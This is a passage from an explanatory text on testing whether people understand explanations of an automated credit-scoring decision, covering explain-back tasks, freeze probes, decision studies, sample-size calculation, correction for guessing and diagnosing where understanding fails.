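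Someone can understand an explanation and still miss an error. They may know exactly how the system added up the points but not know enough about credit records to notice a strange one. To check for this, the lender can ask the same person whether the record is plausible, without showing the score.

#### Explaining it back

An open answer can reveal a misunderstanding that the lender didn't think to include among its options. To score such answers, Hoffman and colleagues suggest splitting an expert's account into separate statements and counting how many appear in the user's. The letter contains at least four important statements: everyone starts at 50, three entries changed the score, the pass mark is 42, and using no more than half the limit would restore six points at once.

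The lender should also count false statements, because a reader could give all four correct points and still claim that the bank keeps a secret blacklist. Two people should score the answers without knowing which display each reader saw. People who write well tend to seem to understand more, and some readers will copy phrases from the letter. It therefore helps to ask readers to explain a different applicant's score.

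For officers who use the system for months, Block and Ragan recommend short, repeated entries in which users describe a pattern they noticed and how they would explain it. These entries can show when a mental model changed and what changed it. But reflecting on a system can improve people's understanding of it, so officers who write entries may understand it better than colleagues who don't.

#### Freezing a task

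A questionnaire at the end comes too late to capture what people supervising a system in real time knew at a particular moment. Researchers who study situation awareness often freeze a simulation without warning, hide the screen, and ask participants what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Hoffman and colleagues describe a related method in which people watched a replay of two software agents competing in a strategy game. The researchers paused the replay every few decisions and asked people to predict an agent's next action. After the action, people described what the agent had done and explained their prediction.

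The lender could interrupt officers three times during a practice session of 60 files, hide the screen, and ask whether the recommendation would change without a disputed payment. Hiding the screen makes this partly a memory test, so an officer who knows where to look up the answer may still fail. Asking some questions with the screen visible would separate memory from understanding. Frequent pauses also disrupt the work and teach officers to memorise what they expect to be asked. The method is of little use for testing the applicant, who can reread her letter whenever she likes.

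#### Decisions

Explanations are often meant to improve people's decisions, but decisions can improve without understanding. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues asked 102 people whether the fat content of meals in photos was above a given level. People were right 46 percent of the time without help, 68 percent with an AI's recommendations, and 74 percent with recommendations and explanations. But the AI was right 75 percent of the time, so someone who accepted every recommendation without reading the explanations would have done slightly better than the group that received them.

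When the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 63 percent of the time if the explanation consisted of similar meals, compared with 48 percent if it listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Yet 63 percent of people preferred the AI that listed ingredients.

A prediction test had not revealed this difference. In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers and were right 64 percent of the time with either kind of explanation. Most of them preferred the similar meals. The researchers suggest that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, which they can ignore when making their own decision. Thinking aloud may also make people study it. When 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task.

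Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues plan to measure how often people's decisions agree with a model's, assuming that agreement is more likely when the model is interpretable and explainable. But agreement with a wrong recommendation could equally mean that someone has not understood. Their planned study of antibiotic prescribing can help distinguish agreement that comes from understanding from agreement that comes from a lack of it, because the model and the medical guideline conflict in some cases. They expect doctors with a weaker grasp of the gist to defer to the model even when it is wrong.

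They also plan to ask people how much they agree with statements of the gist. For the credit letter, these could include "I am just short of approval" and "The lender thinks I will never repay". This would test whether people understood what the score meant, even if they can't do the calculation.

Since each measure has a different weakness, Hoffman and colleagues advise using more than one. They cite a study in which the people who drew better diagrams of a system were not better at predicting it, and another in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well but understood it poorly. For the applicant's letter, the best combination is probably to ask applicants for predictions, including some after a change, and a short reason for each. The lender should also have officers make realistic decisions in which some of the recommendations are wrong.

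### How many people to test

A small test can miss a large improvement. Suppose the lender expects half of the people with the bars to answer its main question correctly, and wants to be able to detect a rise to 65 percent with the letter. The number of people it needs in each group is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two expected shares of correct answers. The value of z₁ is 1.96 if the lender accepts a 5 percent risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and z₂ is 0.84 if it wants an 80 percent chance of detecting one that does. With one question per person, this gives

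n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 167

The three groups therefore need about 500 people in total. With only 20 people in each group, the lender would miss a real improvement of this size about five times out of six. To detect an improvement half as large, it would need about four times as many people, or about 2,000 in total.

Asking each person several similar questions reduces the number of people needed, n, but not in proportion, because someone who gets one question right is more likely to get the next one right. With m questions, the lender can multiply n by [1 + (m − 1)ρ] ÷ m, where ρ measures how alike one person's answers are. If ρ is 0.3, asking five questions reduces n from 167 to about 74 per group.

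The lender should choose its main question and comparison beforehand. If it compares the displays on 20 unrelated questions, it can expect one "significant" difference even if the displays work equally well.

### Correcting for guessing

Suppose the lender tests 167 people in each group and gets these invented results on the question about a new case:

| Group | Correct answers | After correcting for guessing |
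|---|---|---|
| Score only | 31% | 8% |
| Bars | 40% | 20% |
| Letter | 55% | 40% |

The correction assumes that people either know the answer or guess at random. If a share c of them know it and the rest have a chance g of guessing it, the share of correct answers is p = c + (1 − c)g. Rearranging gives

c = (p − g) ÷ (1 − g)

With four options, g is 0.25, so the result for the letter is (0.55 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.40. By this estimate, the letter doubled the share of people who knew the answer, from 20 to 40 percent, although raw scores rose by only 15 points. Forty percent is still well below a target of 80 percent. The gain is also uncertain, because with groups of this size the true difference in raw scores could plausibly be from about 4 to 26 points.

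However, people who misread a display do not guess at random. If most people shown the bars believe everyone starts at 100, they will choose 86, and perhaps only 10 percent will choose 36. The formula then gives −20 percent, which cannot be a share of people. A score below chance suggests that many people are making the same mistake, so the lender should report how many people chose each option.

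The share of correct answers also does not distinguish wrong answers from "cannot tell". People who saw only the score and the refusal cannot work out the answer, so "cannot tell" is an honest reply. A display that leads people to give the wrong answer, 86, instead of "cannot tell" has made things worse, even if the share of correct answers stays the same.

### Finding where understanding failed

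A low score doesn't show what to repair. The lender can find out by asking people who answered wrongly a few more questions: Where did you look? What did you see there? What does that mean for the applicant? What did you think before you saw the display? Their answers, together with a check of the system itself, can separate five kinds of failure:

| What failed | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation doesn't match the system | People predict what the explanation implies, but the system gives a different output | Correct the explanation or remove it; a better layout won't help |
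| The reader didn't notice it | Answers resemble those of the group with no explanation, and improve when someone points to the relevant part | Put it beside the score and cut whatever competes with it |
| The reader misread the chart | The person looks in the right place but reports the wrong quantity, such as "−14 is my score" | Label the chart more clearly or replace it with a sentence |
| The reader drew the wrong meaning | The person reads the values correctly but concludes, for example, that the longest bar is what to fix first | Say what the values mean for the decision and which conclusion doesn't follow |
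| The reader held to an earlier belief | The person can repeat what the display says but gives the same answer as before seeing it | Name the belief, correct it, and give an example that people can check |

The lender should first check that the explanation matches the system, because otherwise it may blame readers for an error in the explanation. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, someone could have read a misplaced highlight correctly and still predicted the wrong answer.

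The last two failures are easy to confuse because in both, people read the display correctly but reach the wrong conclusion. The answers that half of each group gave beforehand help separate them. Someone who had no view about the starting score and then concluded from the bars that it was 100 drew the wrong meaning from the display. Someone who was already sure it was 100 may explain the evidence away: "It says 50, but they must have taken the other 50 off first." Hoffman and colleagues call such arguments *knowledge shields* because they protect a simple but misleading idea from correction. Repeating the number in larger type is unlikely to change that person's mind. Showing them an applicant with an empty file, who scores exactly 50, would probably work better.

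In the invented results, 100 of the 167 people shown the bars gave a wrong answer. Suppose the follow-up questions show that 15 of them hadn't noticed the bars, 10 had misread them, 20 had misunderstood what they meant, and 55 still believed that everyone starts at 100. Redrawing the chart would then help at most 10 people directly, while a sentence correcting the belief could help 55. The lender should add that sentence first and test it on new people, because those who took the first test may have learned the answer from its questions.
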